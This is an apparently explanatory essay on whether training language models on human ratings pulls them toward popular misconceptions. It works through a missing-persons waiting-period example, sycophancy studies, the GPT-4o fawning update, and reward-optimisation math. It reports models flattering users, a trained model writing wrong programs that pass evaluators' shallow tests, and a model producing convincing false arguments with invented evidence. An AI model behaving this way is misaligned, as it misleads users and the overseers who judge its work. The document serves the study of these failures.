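# Whether training on user preferences makes language models default to popular beliefs, and how to test it

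## The claim and the training steps it concerns

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic first train a model on an enormous body of text, then train it further, partly on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Preference optimisation means training a model to produce answers that people, or a second model trained on people's choices, rate higher. The people may be hired annotators or ordinary users pressing a thumbs-up button.

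Raters often cannot check the answers they judge, and can then only reward what seems true. What seems true to most raters is presumably close to what most people believe. This leads to the suspicion that preference optimisation pulls models towards popular beliefs, which are usually but not always true.

### One question, four targets

Police in the United States generally don't make people wait before reporting someone missing, though a lot of people would say the wait is 24 or 48 hours. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) compares several ways of training a model on ratings, and the model from the standard procedure answered that the waiting period is typically 24 to 48 hours. Two models from modified procedures avoided the error. One suggested contacting the local police, and the other advised filing a report as soon as possible after a few hours without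 word. The example illustrates the worry that training on preferences makes models default to popular beliefs, but it doesn't prove it, because it is one answer from one model, and the same model correctly denied that common vaccines permanently modify DNA. Establishing that most people believe in the 24-hour wait would also take a survey.

A model's answer to this question could follow any of four things:

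1. What is true. There is no wait, so report at once.
2. What most people believe. The believed share of an answer is the proportion of a named population that holds it to be true, and the popular answer is the one with the largest believed share, whether or not it is true. Here that is probably a day or two.
3. What this user believes. Someone writes, "I know I have to wait a week, but what can I do until then?" A model that goes along with the week gives an answer that is neither true nor popular.
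4. What people have most often written. Police forces and charities write about missing persons mostly to deny that there is a wait, while crime fiction repeats it. A count of the text could come out either way, whatever a survey found.

### The claim as a causal statement

The claim is that preference optimisation makes the popular answer more probable than it was after pretraining, and that some of this increase is due to the answer's popularity rather than its truth. A hypothetical comparison would use two training runs with the same text, questions and candidate answers, but with raters who believe in the 24-hour wait in one run and raters who know it is a myth in the other. If the claim is right, the first model will be more likely to say "24 hours". If the raters' beliefs make no difference, the claim is false, even if both models often repeat the myth.

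A simple equation separates the parts. Let p be the probability that a model gives a certain answer, and let Δ be the change in the log-odds of that answer, ln(p/(1−p)), from just before preference optimisation to just after. Then write

Δ = c + τ·T + γ·S

where T is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, S is the believed share, and c is a constant. The coefficient τ is what an answer gains by being true, and γ is what it gains by being popular at a given level of truth. The claim is that γ is greater than zero. Because Δ starts from the model as it stood before the ratings, whatever the text had already taught it drops out. A positive γ in ordinary data would still fall short of proof, since popular answers also tend to come in familiar wording, and raters may simply like familiar wording.

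None of this is obviously bad, because most popular beliefs are true, at least among the things people ask about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the popular answer is correct on 90 of 100 questions. Training that rewarded only popularity would make the popular answer more likely on all 100, while training that rewarded only truth would make it more likely on those 90 and less likely on the other 10. Nobody could tell the two apart on the 90 questions where the popular answer is correct. If the model answered 80 questions correctly before training, switching entirely to popular answers would raise its score to 90, which any laboratory would report as an improvement. All ten remaining errors would then be shared misconceptions, and users are least likely to catch errors they already believe.

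Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the responses, while most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of respondents. But some meant sourced claims, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. That is a fair amount of demand for something other than majority belief, but raters can't express it by choosing between two answers, because the record doesn't include the reason for their choice.

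### Three complaints that sound similar

A language model could give the wrong answer about missing persons because its training never supplied the right one, not because the wrong one is popular. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on ratings can also weaken the link between a model's claims and the truth without any loss of knowledge. The paper measures how closely a model's explicit claims follow the facts shown to it, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The value fell from 0.575 before RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference optimisation) to 0.269 afterwards. The 95% interval for the drop is 0.278 to 0.334, so chance is a poor explanation. The model's internal beliefs, which the paper estimates from multiple-choice answers, did not degrade in the same way, so ignorance can't fully explain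 the drop in this experiment. The paper attributes the drop to training for immediate user satisfaction, but its measurement doesn't include what most people believe, so it can't show whether the model's claims moved towards popular belief.

Another complaint is that models agree with whoever is talking to them, which researchers call sycophancy, or more plainly, user agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as endorsing a false stance that the user's message conveys, either openly or through the framing of the question. The paper stresses that the rater bias behind it can favour "yes" for a user who leans yes and "no" for a user who leans no, so it isn't a general tilt towards one side of a debate. A popular default is a general tilt and falls outside this definition, because the model gives everyone the same answer, including users who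 believe something else.

Researchers usually test for sycophancy by asking a neutral question, asking it again with a user's mistaken belief added, and counting how often the answer changes. This test uses the neutral answer as its baseline, so it can't detect whether preference optimisation has already changed that answer. A model could get a perfect score and still tell everyone who asks the neutral question to wait 24 hours.

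The two effects may share a cause, though. Shapira and colleagues describe self-agreement, a rater's tendency to favour the response that matches the rater's own belief. They use it to explain why models agree with users, but it can also affect ratings when the question expresses no opinion. A rater who thinks there is a waiting period, for example, can prefer an answer that says so. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, without testing it, that ratings produce more sycophantic models when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as a user does by pressing thumbs-up.

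The claim about popular belief concerns which answer models converge on, so it differs from the complaint that all models sound alike, which is about how little their answers vary. Models could all converge on the truth, or on a metaphor. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) looked for this kind of sameness in metaphors, and "time is a river" is neither a popular misconception nor an error.

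### The default answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question and samples from that distribution each time someone asks, so its answer can vary. The default answer is the mode of the distribution, which is the answer the model gives most often to a neutral question. A neutral question states no opinion and asks for no particular style.

A model's most common answer can make up a large majority of its answers or only a small plurality. Fortier and colleagues drew 100 metaphors per topic from a model they had trained. The most common metaphor for time was "river", at 48%, while the most common for hope was "window", at only 13%. Both are defaults, but a user who asks for a metaphor for hope will usually get one other than "window".

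Most people ask a factual question once and read one answer, so those who get the more common answer don't see that the model gives another one 40% of the time. A small shift in probability is more likely to change the default when two answers are almost equally likely. If training moves the 24-hour answer from 45% to 55% and "report at once" from 55% to 45%, the default flips. If training moves the 24-hour answer from 5% to 15%, the default stays the same, although the myth now reaches three times as many people. A test of the claim therefore has to record the probability of each answer as well as which answer is most likely.

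### Where belief can enter, stage by stage

In pretraining, the first step, the model learns to predict text. The result is a base model, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe as a document generator that reflects the biases of its data. People's beliefs reach the model through what they write, and some people write far more than others. A patent lawyer may contribute thousands of pages, while most people contribute very little. Developers skew the sample further by filtering it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than ten trillion tokens (word fragments) of text for the company's flagship model, and names academic, patent, legal and government sites among the main sources crawled, alongside community sites. A base model trained on that mixture might well start out closer to the beliefs of experts than to those of the public.

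The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions, so it can pick up the beliefs of whoever wrote them. Increasingly, the writer is another model. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data for Astra, and says that specialised models may generate examples for instruction following. If earlier raters shaped those models, the raters' beliefs can reach a new model through its examples before anyone has rated its answers. This is a problem for any comparison that treats the model after SFT as unaffected by ratings.

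A single stray example probably does little harm. When Fortier and colleagues added one "time is a sandwich" metaphor to the fine-tuning data, the model kept comparing time to a river. It adopted implausible metaphors of this kind only after five to seven copies. A model picks up a popular misconception more easily, because the pretraining text already contains it many times.

The claim concerns preference optimisation. In RLHF, raters compare answers, and developers train a reward model on those choices to give new answers a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers, multiplying each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the ranked answers. Raters' beliefs can directly affect the training data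 in both methods, because someone who believes in the waiting period picks the answer that mentions it.

Developers can also have a model judge answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model compares answers against a list of written principles. Shapira and colleagues take their results as support for such methods, because the methods avoid inheriting human annotators' biases. That seems right for a rater's wish to please, but it is less convincing for shared misconceptions. The judging model learned from human text, and perhaps from earlier human ratings, so it can reproduce the same wrong answers.

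In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program or an answer key determines the reward, for example by checking whether code passes its tests. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward still favours wrong answers, the checker is badly specified. People's beliefs can affect the reward only through the person who writes the key and the choice of which questions get one. Test suites and proof checkers don't cover everyday factual questions, such as those about missing-person reports. An answer key could, but someone would have to look up each answer and get it right.

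The open model families Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 follow this order (SFT, then DPO, then RLVR). Fortier and colleagues found that answers in both families were already strikingly alike after SFT, which is one reason not to attribute every feature of the finished model to ratings. Commercial laboratories may mix or repeat the stages.

### What the laboratories disclose

Current models are trained on preferences. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), published in July for Claude Opus 5, lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training text. Anthropic may also train on chats if the user presses a feedback button or otherwise allows it, and on data from employees' use of internal models. In the model's system card, Anthropic adds that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection" and that, after pretraining, it trains the model toward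 the values in Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how the model should behave. Neither document gives the relative weight of human preferences and the constitution in training.

OpenAI's summary for Astra gives less detail on this point. It covers interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, synthetic data, and material from vendors and experienced professionals, but does not mention ratings or reward models. In the Astra system card, OpenAI credits better alignment partly to "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could equally mean grading by people, by a model or against an answer key. OpenAI researchers are more direct in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), where they call reward models the predominant mechanism in RLHF, say that "millions of human preference judgments" go into them, and warn that the models can pick up labelling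 artefacts and unintended biases.

OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* gives the most detailed disclosure, published after an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model fawning. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. According to the passages in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened a primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Training therefore used at least two reward signals, with opposing effects on sycophancy. OpenAI also described small trials in which it looks at users' thumbs and side-by-side preferences before it releases a candidate model. These trials are another, easily overlooked way to favor popular beliefs. Even if no ratings were used in training, choosing between finished models by user approval would select for whatever users approve of.

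In a later and in some ways clearer case, the word "goblin" became more common in ChatGPT's output over successive releases. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*. The company suspected its personality training, and its search led to one reward signal. The case concerns a word rather than a belief, but it shows that a quirk can reach a product before its developers know they have rewarded it.

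Outsiders cannot tell from the published training summaries for Opus 5 and Astra how many ratings were used, who the raters are, whether they have time or instructions to check facts, or how much their choices count compared with answer keys and written principles. European law partly explains these omissions. The AI Act requires the summaries, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) extends them to every stage of training, including alignment. But it does not require companies to disclose the exact mix of data, and it is designed to protect the details of how they train their models.

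*GPAI Training Transparency*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, grades the published summaries. It gives Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Opus 5 a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 a D+ on both. The group found no summaries for 46 other models that it thinks need one. So for the models most people use, we know that preferences enter training, but almost nothing is public about whose beliefs come with them. Open families like Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 are much better places to look for the effect, because researchers can sample the model after each stage.

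## What people reward when they rate answers

A rater compares two answers to the question about missing persons, one that advises waiting 24 hours and one that says to call the police now. The rater could choose either one for several quite different reasons.

The rater may have looked the matter up, or may already believe in the 24-hour wait and pick the answer that agrees. If the user's message reveals an opinion, the rater may side with the user. A rater with no opinion and no time to check may pick the answer that reads as more confident and complete.

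Public belief enters the data through raters' preference for answers they already agree with, so the data reflects the beliefs of the raters rather than the public as a whole. A pool of retired police officers, for example, would push a model away from the 24-hour myth. Raters who check answers favour the truth if their source is sound, but a hurried web search may only turn up the myth again. Raters who side with the user reward that user's opinion, so users with opposite opinions push the model in opposite directions, and a neutral question gives raters no opinion to side with. A preference for confident, complete answers doesn't favour any particular belief, but it could help popular answers a little, because "wait 24 hours" is short and definite, while the truth often needs a qualification or two.

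An invented example suggests that a minority of careful raters can outvote a widespread belief. Suppose 70 of every 100 raters believe a popular myth and everyone votes by belief. The myth wins 70 to 30. Now suppose 30 of the 100, with the same initial mix of beliefs as everyone else, look up the answer and vote accordingly. The myth keeps 70% of the other 70 votes, which is 49, and loses 51 to 49. In general, the myth's share of the vote is (1 − k)·S, where S is the share of raters who believe it and k is the share who check. If S is 90%, k has to exceed about 44% for the myth to lose.

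### Agreeing with the user in Anthropic's data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for some of these reasons in real preference data. The models date from 2023 and earlier, so the results are dated, but few later studies analyze the ratings so directly. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found that even a hesitant wrong suggestion from the user ("I think the answer is Nitrogen, but I'm really not sure") could lower accuracy, by up to 27% for Meta's Llama 2. They then examined whether the ratings had taught the models to do this.

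They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a set of human preference judgements that Anthropic had published. OpenAI's GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the human choice from these comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

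Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how much raters reward that feature when all other features are equal, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The model predicted 71.3% of the choices it was not trained on, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

No single feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs had one of the largest effects. Truthfulness also raised the probability, and because the regression includes both features, the estimated effect of matching the user's beliefs controls for truthfulness. When Sharma and colleagues varied the analysis, matching the user's beliefs remained among the strongest features, though not always the strongest.

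This analysis is limited as evidence about popular belief in two ways. GPT-4 labeled which answer was more truthful, so wherever its labels reflected a common misconception, the regression would have counted the myth as truthful. Also, none of the 23 features records what the rater believed. The analysis measures support for the user, and when the rater also played the user, the user's beliefs are the rater's own.

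The other experiment by Sharma and colleagues comes closer. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half of them from a podcast on health fads and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common errors. GPT-4 suggested the rest. In each test, a user states a misconception, such as that the sun looks yellow from space, and asks for a comment. The false reply agrees with the user. To make it as persuasive as possible, the researchers had a model write 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest (best-of-N). One true reply only objects ("Actually, that doesn't seem right to me"), while another explains the error.

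The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the false reply above the bare objection 95% of the time. But a bare objection is a poor answer, and a reader who wanted to learn something might well prefer the false one. The false reply usually scored below the explained correction, though it still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Since adding an explanation to the truth made such a large difference, much of the false reply's advantage over the bare objection seems to have come from being more complete.

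Sharma and colleagues also asked five crowdworkers to compare the false reply and the explained correction in each pair, without checking facts online. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sympathy for the user is a weaker explanation here than in the first analysis, because the crowdworkers were judging a stranger's mistake. Some of them may have shared the misconception, and others may have found the false reply's argument convincing. The experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody asked the crowdworkers beforehand what they believed. The difficulty levels can't separate them either, because they are based on Claude 2's estimates of how likely each misconception was to be true, and a survey of people might rank the same 266 statements quite differently.

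The crowdworkers saw unusually persuasive falsehoods that the researchers had asked a model to write. An ordinary rater more often compares two answers that were both meant to be correct.

Optimising answers against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the reward model picked the best of N answers from an ordinary assistant, two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured fell. During Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning, two kinds rose, though the model was already sycophantic before that stage began. The reward model failed most clearly on the hardest misconceptions, when it picked from 4,096 replies by a model instructed to be sycophantic. It chose a sycophantic reply for 75% of these misconceptions. A perfect judge would have done so for only about 25%, where none of the replies was truthful. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model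 scored a sycophantic reply above an available truthful one.

### Convincing answers about an unfamiliar text

People have opinions about vaccines or the sun, but they rarely have any about what happens in a story they have never seen. A reading test is therefore a good way to check whether they favor confident and complete answers, mostly apart from any preference for answers they already agree with. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. A model had to choose between the correct answer and the wrong answer that had received the most votes from earlier readers, and then argue for its choice. They also used APPS, a collection of programming problems.

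Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train one model to answer reading questions and another to write programs, and showed people each model's output from before and after training. They hired 35 experienced readers to judge the reading answers, gave them the passage and three minutes per question, and paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program, and could run it and write their own tests. Each task had 250 questions.

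People approved of the models' output more often after training, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions (with two different reward models) and by 14.3 points on the programs, but the output was hardly ever more correct. Wen and colleagues also compared the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that people accept as right, before and after training, using only questions that the model got wrong both times.

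| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. Wrong arguments had become harder to catch. Before training, the model sometimes started out defending one option and ended up defending the other, and its invented evidence could be nonsense. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics looked credible.

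In a pilot, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model then produced wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote. Raters could miss errors in factual answers in the same way if their checks are shallow, such as ten seconds on a search engine.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs in the training setup may explain a significant part of these findings. They found in the code that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage during training, so the reward could reflect how plausible an argument sounded but not whether it was right. The model being trained was given only the opening of each passage, cut off at 482 tokens, and GPT-4o rated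 these openings insufficient to settle the question in 86% to 88% of cases. Without the necessary information in either model's input, training could teach little except how to sound right. About 30% to 35% of the programming problems also lost part of their text, but the three critics doubt that such flaws explain most of the effect on that task.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version with the general reward model. They gave the model and its judge the whole passage, which meant switching from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose above 70%, compared with about 50% in the original, which is chance when there are two options. When they cut the passage again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. So the missing text explains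 why the model failed to learn the task, but the fall in accuracy evidently also depended on the older model or its prompts.

The original authors replied that they made the judge blind deliberately, to imitate real people, who often lack the time to check a long text. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentions neither choice. They tested one of the three settings and didn't repeat the part with human readers, so the false-positive rates in the table remain valid measurements of how people judged those particular outputs. But the inference that a standard training run would produce similar outputs no longer holds, at least for the reading task. Fluri has since joined Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) in a broader complaint, *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*,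 about weak designs and overinterpreted results in research on deception and sycophancy.

For questions about popular belief, the blind judge is somewhat realistic, because a rater who judges the missing-person answer from memory also works without the text. But that rater already has a belief about the answer, which the blind reward model did not. A current language model has also probably read that there is no waiting period, whereas the model in the experiment had never seen most of the story. The repaired version is more encouraging, because it shows that the same kind of training improves accuracy when the judge has the facts.

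Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in real products. But the approval in those cases came from users, which they consider importantly different from the annotator feedback that standard RLHF relies on. An employer can give annotators instructions, sources, time and a bonus for being right. A user judges an answer to their own question, is usually unpaid, and may have a stake in hearing a particular reply. Two of the reasons for a high rating, agreement with the rater's beliefs and flattery of the person asking, are separate for annotators but combined for users, who rate answers to their own questions. Comparing users' own ratings with those of independent raters would show how much this matters.

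### How much opinion is behind a rating

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that raters always have a reason for their choices. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, partly to be cooperative, and may answer differently a few months later. Such responses are called non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from genuine preferences, preferences formed on the spot, and mistakes such as not reading the answer.

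They searched two datasets for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, one participant rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one person gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor the maximum harm rating of 100 and a reworded version a 0. These are extreme cases, but when two PluriHarms prompts meant the same thing, a person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time.

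The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, and removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The choice of raters can therefore change what the majority "prefers", though the study doesn't settle which majority was right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent, so the limits of the scale may explain part of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would give a better reward model.

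These are ratings of harm and values, and nobody has shown the same pattern for factual answers. If raters without an opinion clicked at random, they would only weaken the influence of belief on the ratings. If 70% believe in the waiting period and 40% of all clicks are random, the myth's share of clicks falls from 70% to 62%. But raters without an opinion may instead choose whichever answer is longer, more confident or more familiar in its wording (a preference for familiar wording is called typicality bias). Non-attitudes also make it harder to measure how many people believe the myth. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results can shift dramatically when people may answer "I don't know", so a survey that forces a choice would count some guesses about the waiting period as beliefs.

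An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that asking raters to explain their choices is an unreliable remedy. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then justified their choices. In 200 of these trials, Wu secretly replaced the chosen answer with the rejected one on the page where participants wrote their justification. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. Psychologists call this choice blindness and had earlier found it with photographs of faces.

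One participant, choosing between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, picked the one about the planet Venus. The page then presented the other explanation, that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". So even on a factual question, a person can defend an answer as accurate just after rejecting it.

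The 91% figure doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice, and a normal training pipeline records the choice itself. Wu also showed the replacement on a page by itself, which made it harder to spot than if it had been next to the original. But a rater who says "I chose this because it's accurate" may be making up the reason after the fact, so researchers who want to know whether raters check answers or just favor those that match their own beliefs will have to vary what raters know and believe.

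The choices were not very stable either. Wu's participants agreed with the original annotators' hh-rlhf labels on only 56.1% of pairs, where coin flips would give 50%. If each pair had one better answer and both groups were equally good at spotting it, each would have to pick it about two-thirds of the time to agree this often (0.675² + 0.325² ≈ 0.56). Wu then trained reward models on the same data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer tracking accuracy would hardly notice. With half reversed, the labels no longer showed which answer was better, and the models' scores followed length more closely.

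People's descriptions of what they want are clearer than their clicks, but they conflict with one another. In the responses that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed, most people who asked for truthfulness just said "factual" or "accurate". Besides those who wanted expert opinion or unpopular views, some wanted all sides laid out so they could decide for themselves, and a smaller group trusted peer review or fact-checking. Many asked the model to admit when it isn't sure. The boundaries between these categories are blurry, and two people who independently coded a sample of the responses agreed only moderately (κ = 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

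People with these different definitions could choose different answers from the same pair. Someone who wants expert consensus might choose the plain statement that there is no waiting period, while someone who wants all sides might prefer an answer that treats the myth respectfully.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a GPT-4o update that made the model fawn over users. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, incorporated newer data, and made better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

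According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the combined model also generally scored well on offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and none of the tests used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, since it measured much the same kind of approval that the new signal had rewarded in training.

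By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Besides flattering people, the withdrawn model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and described the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

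The episode shows a model agreeing with each user, which is different from converging on public belief. Two people with opposite opinions could each have heard that they were right, which would have made the answers they received less alike. OpenAI's posts describe no neutral question on which the update replaced a true answer with a popular one. They also don't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI's early assessment is that several changes together caused the problem, and it thinks user feedback probably amplified it.

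Even so, the same ratings could favour popular answers when users don't reveal their beliefs. Suppose that 70% of the people who ask about missing persons believe they must wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing, and that everyone gives a thumbs-up to an answer that matches their belief. If a user mentions a belief, the model gets the most approval by repeating it. If the question is neutral, the model has no evidence of the user's belief, and "24 hours" gets approval 70% of the time, against 30% for the correct answer. The same ratings would then train the model to be sycophantic on opinionated questions and to give the popular answer on neutral ones. The distinction would be less clear for a model that remembers a user's earlier conversations, because those may reveal the user's belief even when the question is neutral.

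Much of this depends on users already having a belief. Many people ask how long to wait because they don't know, so they can only reward an answer for sounding right. They may find out it was wrong when they call the police, but by then they have probably already rated it, if they rated it at all. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which might allow training to take some of these discoveries into account.

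## How ratings become a default answer

Suppose 70 of every 100 raters who compare "wait 24 hours" with "report at once" choose the wait, whatever their reasons. A model trained on those choices can end up repeating the myth 11% of the time or 99% of the time, rather than about 70%, depending on how likely it was to repeat it beforehand and how hard the developers train it.

### From choices to scores

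Call the popular false answer P and the true answer T. Raters choose between pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that gives each answer y a number, r(y). To connect the scores with the choices, they usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores predict an even split, a difference of 1 predicts that 73% of raters choose the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 3 predicts 95%. Developers adjust the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 70% of raters choose P over T, the best fit is

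r(P) − r(T) = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85

This is the reward gap between the two answers. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. The gap measures only how lopsided the vote was, so a 70/30 split produces 0.85 whether the question is harmless trivia or about a missing child.

### From scores to probabilities

The language model already gives P and T with some probability. If developers trained it only to maximise the score, it would end up giving P every time. It might also drift into strange text that happens to score well. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and train the language model to maximise

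average of r(y) − (1/β)·KL(π‖π_base)

Here π_base(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after preference optimisation. Despite the label "base", the starting model has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π_base(y)) over the new model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two models diverge. A larger β gives the penalty less weight, so β measures optimisation pressure.

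The solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score:

π(y) ∝ π_base(y)·exp(β·r(y))

With only two answers, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a simpler rule:

ln(π(P)/π(T)) = ln(π_base(P)/π_base(T)) + β·(r(P) − r(T))

So training adds β times the reward gap to the log-odds of P. The table applies this rule to several cases.

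| Raters who choose P | P before training | P at β = 1 | P at β = 3 | P at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 70% | 93% | 99% |
| 70% | 5% | 11% | 40% | 78% |
| 49% (30% of raters check) | 50% | 49% | 47% | 45% |
| 35% (half of raters check) | 50% | 35% | 14% | 4% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, training with a pressure of β = 1 makes it give each answer as often as raters chose it. Higher values exaggerate the majority's preference. At β = 5, the 30% of raters who chose the true answer have almost no effect on what users read.

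In the second row, the starting model gives T 95% of the time. Mild pressure does little harm, and T remains the default answer until β reaches about 3.5. But starting with a high probability of T only delays the switch to P, because each unit increase in β adds the same amount to the log-odds of P, whatever P's starting probability.

The last two rows again include raters who check, and 70% of the other raters choose P. Once 29% of raters check, training pushes the model away from P instead of toward it. Just past that point the effect is tiny, because a 49/51 vote produces a reward gap of only −0.04. When half of the raters check, the same training nearly eliminates the myth.

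Careless clicking also shrinks the gap. When 40% of clicks are random, the gap falls from 0.85 to 0.49, and at β = 5, P rises from 5% to only 38%, instead of 78%. Random clicking works like lower pressure and never changes which answer gains.

Many papers use β for the inverse of the pressure. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write the optimum with exp(R/β), so a smaller β means more pressure. They set β to 0.02 in one training run, which corresponds to a pressure of 50 when β multiplies the score. They also point out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the pressure by it, so the values 1, 3 and 5 in the table apply only to scores on the Bradley-Terry scale. The formula describes where training ends up if it runs to completion, and a 600-step run like theirs may stop before then.

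In the ideal case, DPO reaches the same optimum by treating the log of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities as the score.

Δ, the change in log-odds from the first section, is therefore β times the reward gap. A researcher who samples a model before and after training can measure only this product, not β or the reward gap separately. Comparisons between questions are safer, because β is the same for every question in a run.

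### When a trait becomes more common

Real models don't choose between two fixed sentences. They can phrase the myth in thousands of ways, some of which score well and some badly. Shapira and colleagues work out what happens in this general case. They let g(y) be any trait of an answer that can be given a bounded number, for example 1 if the answer advises waiting and 0 if it doesn't. At the optimum, training changes the average of g by exactly

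Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the same answers. So a trait becomes more common when answers with it tend to have high values of e^(βr), and less common when they tend to have low ones. The identity holds at any pressure and for scores from any source.

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change becomes

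p(1 − p)·(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting probability of the trait, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among answers that have it, and m₀ is the average among those that don't. In the 70/30 example at β = 1, set r(T) to 0, so that m₁ is 2.33 and m₀ is 1. From an even start, p(1 − p) is 0.25 and Z is 1.67, so P gains 20 points and reaches 70%. From a 5% start, p(1 − p) is only 0.0475, and P gains 6 points.

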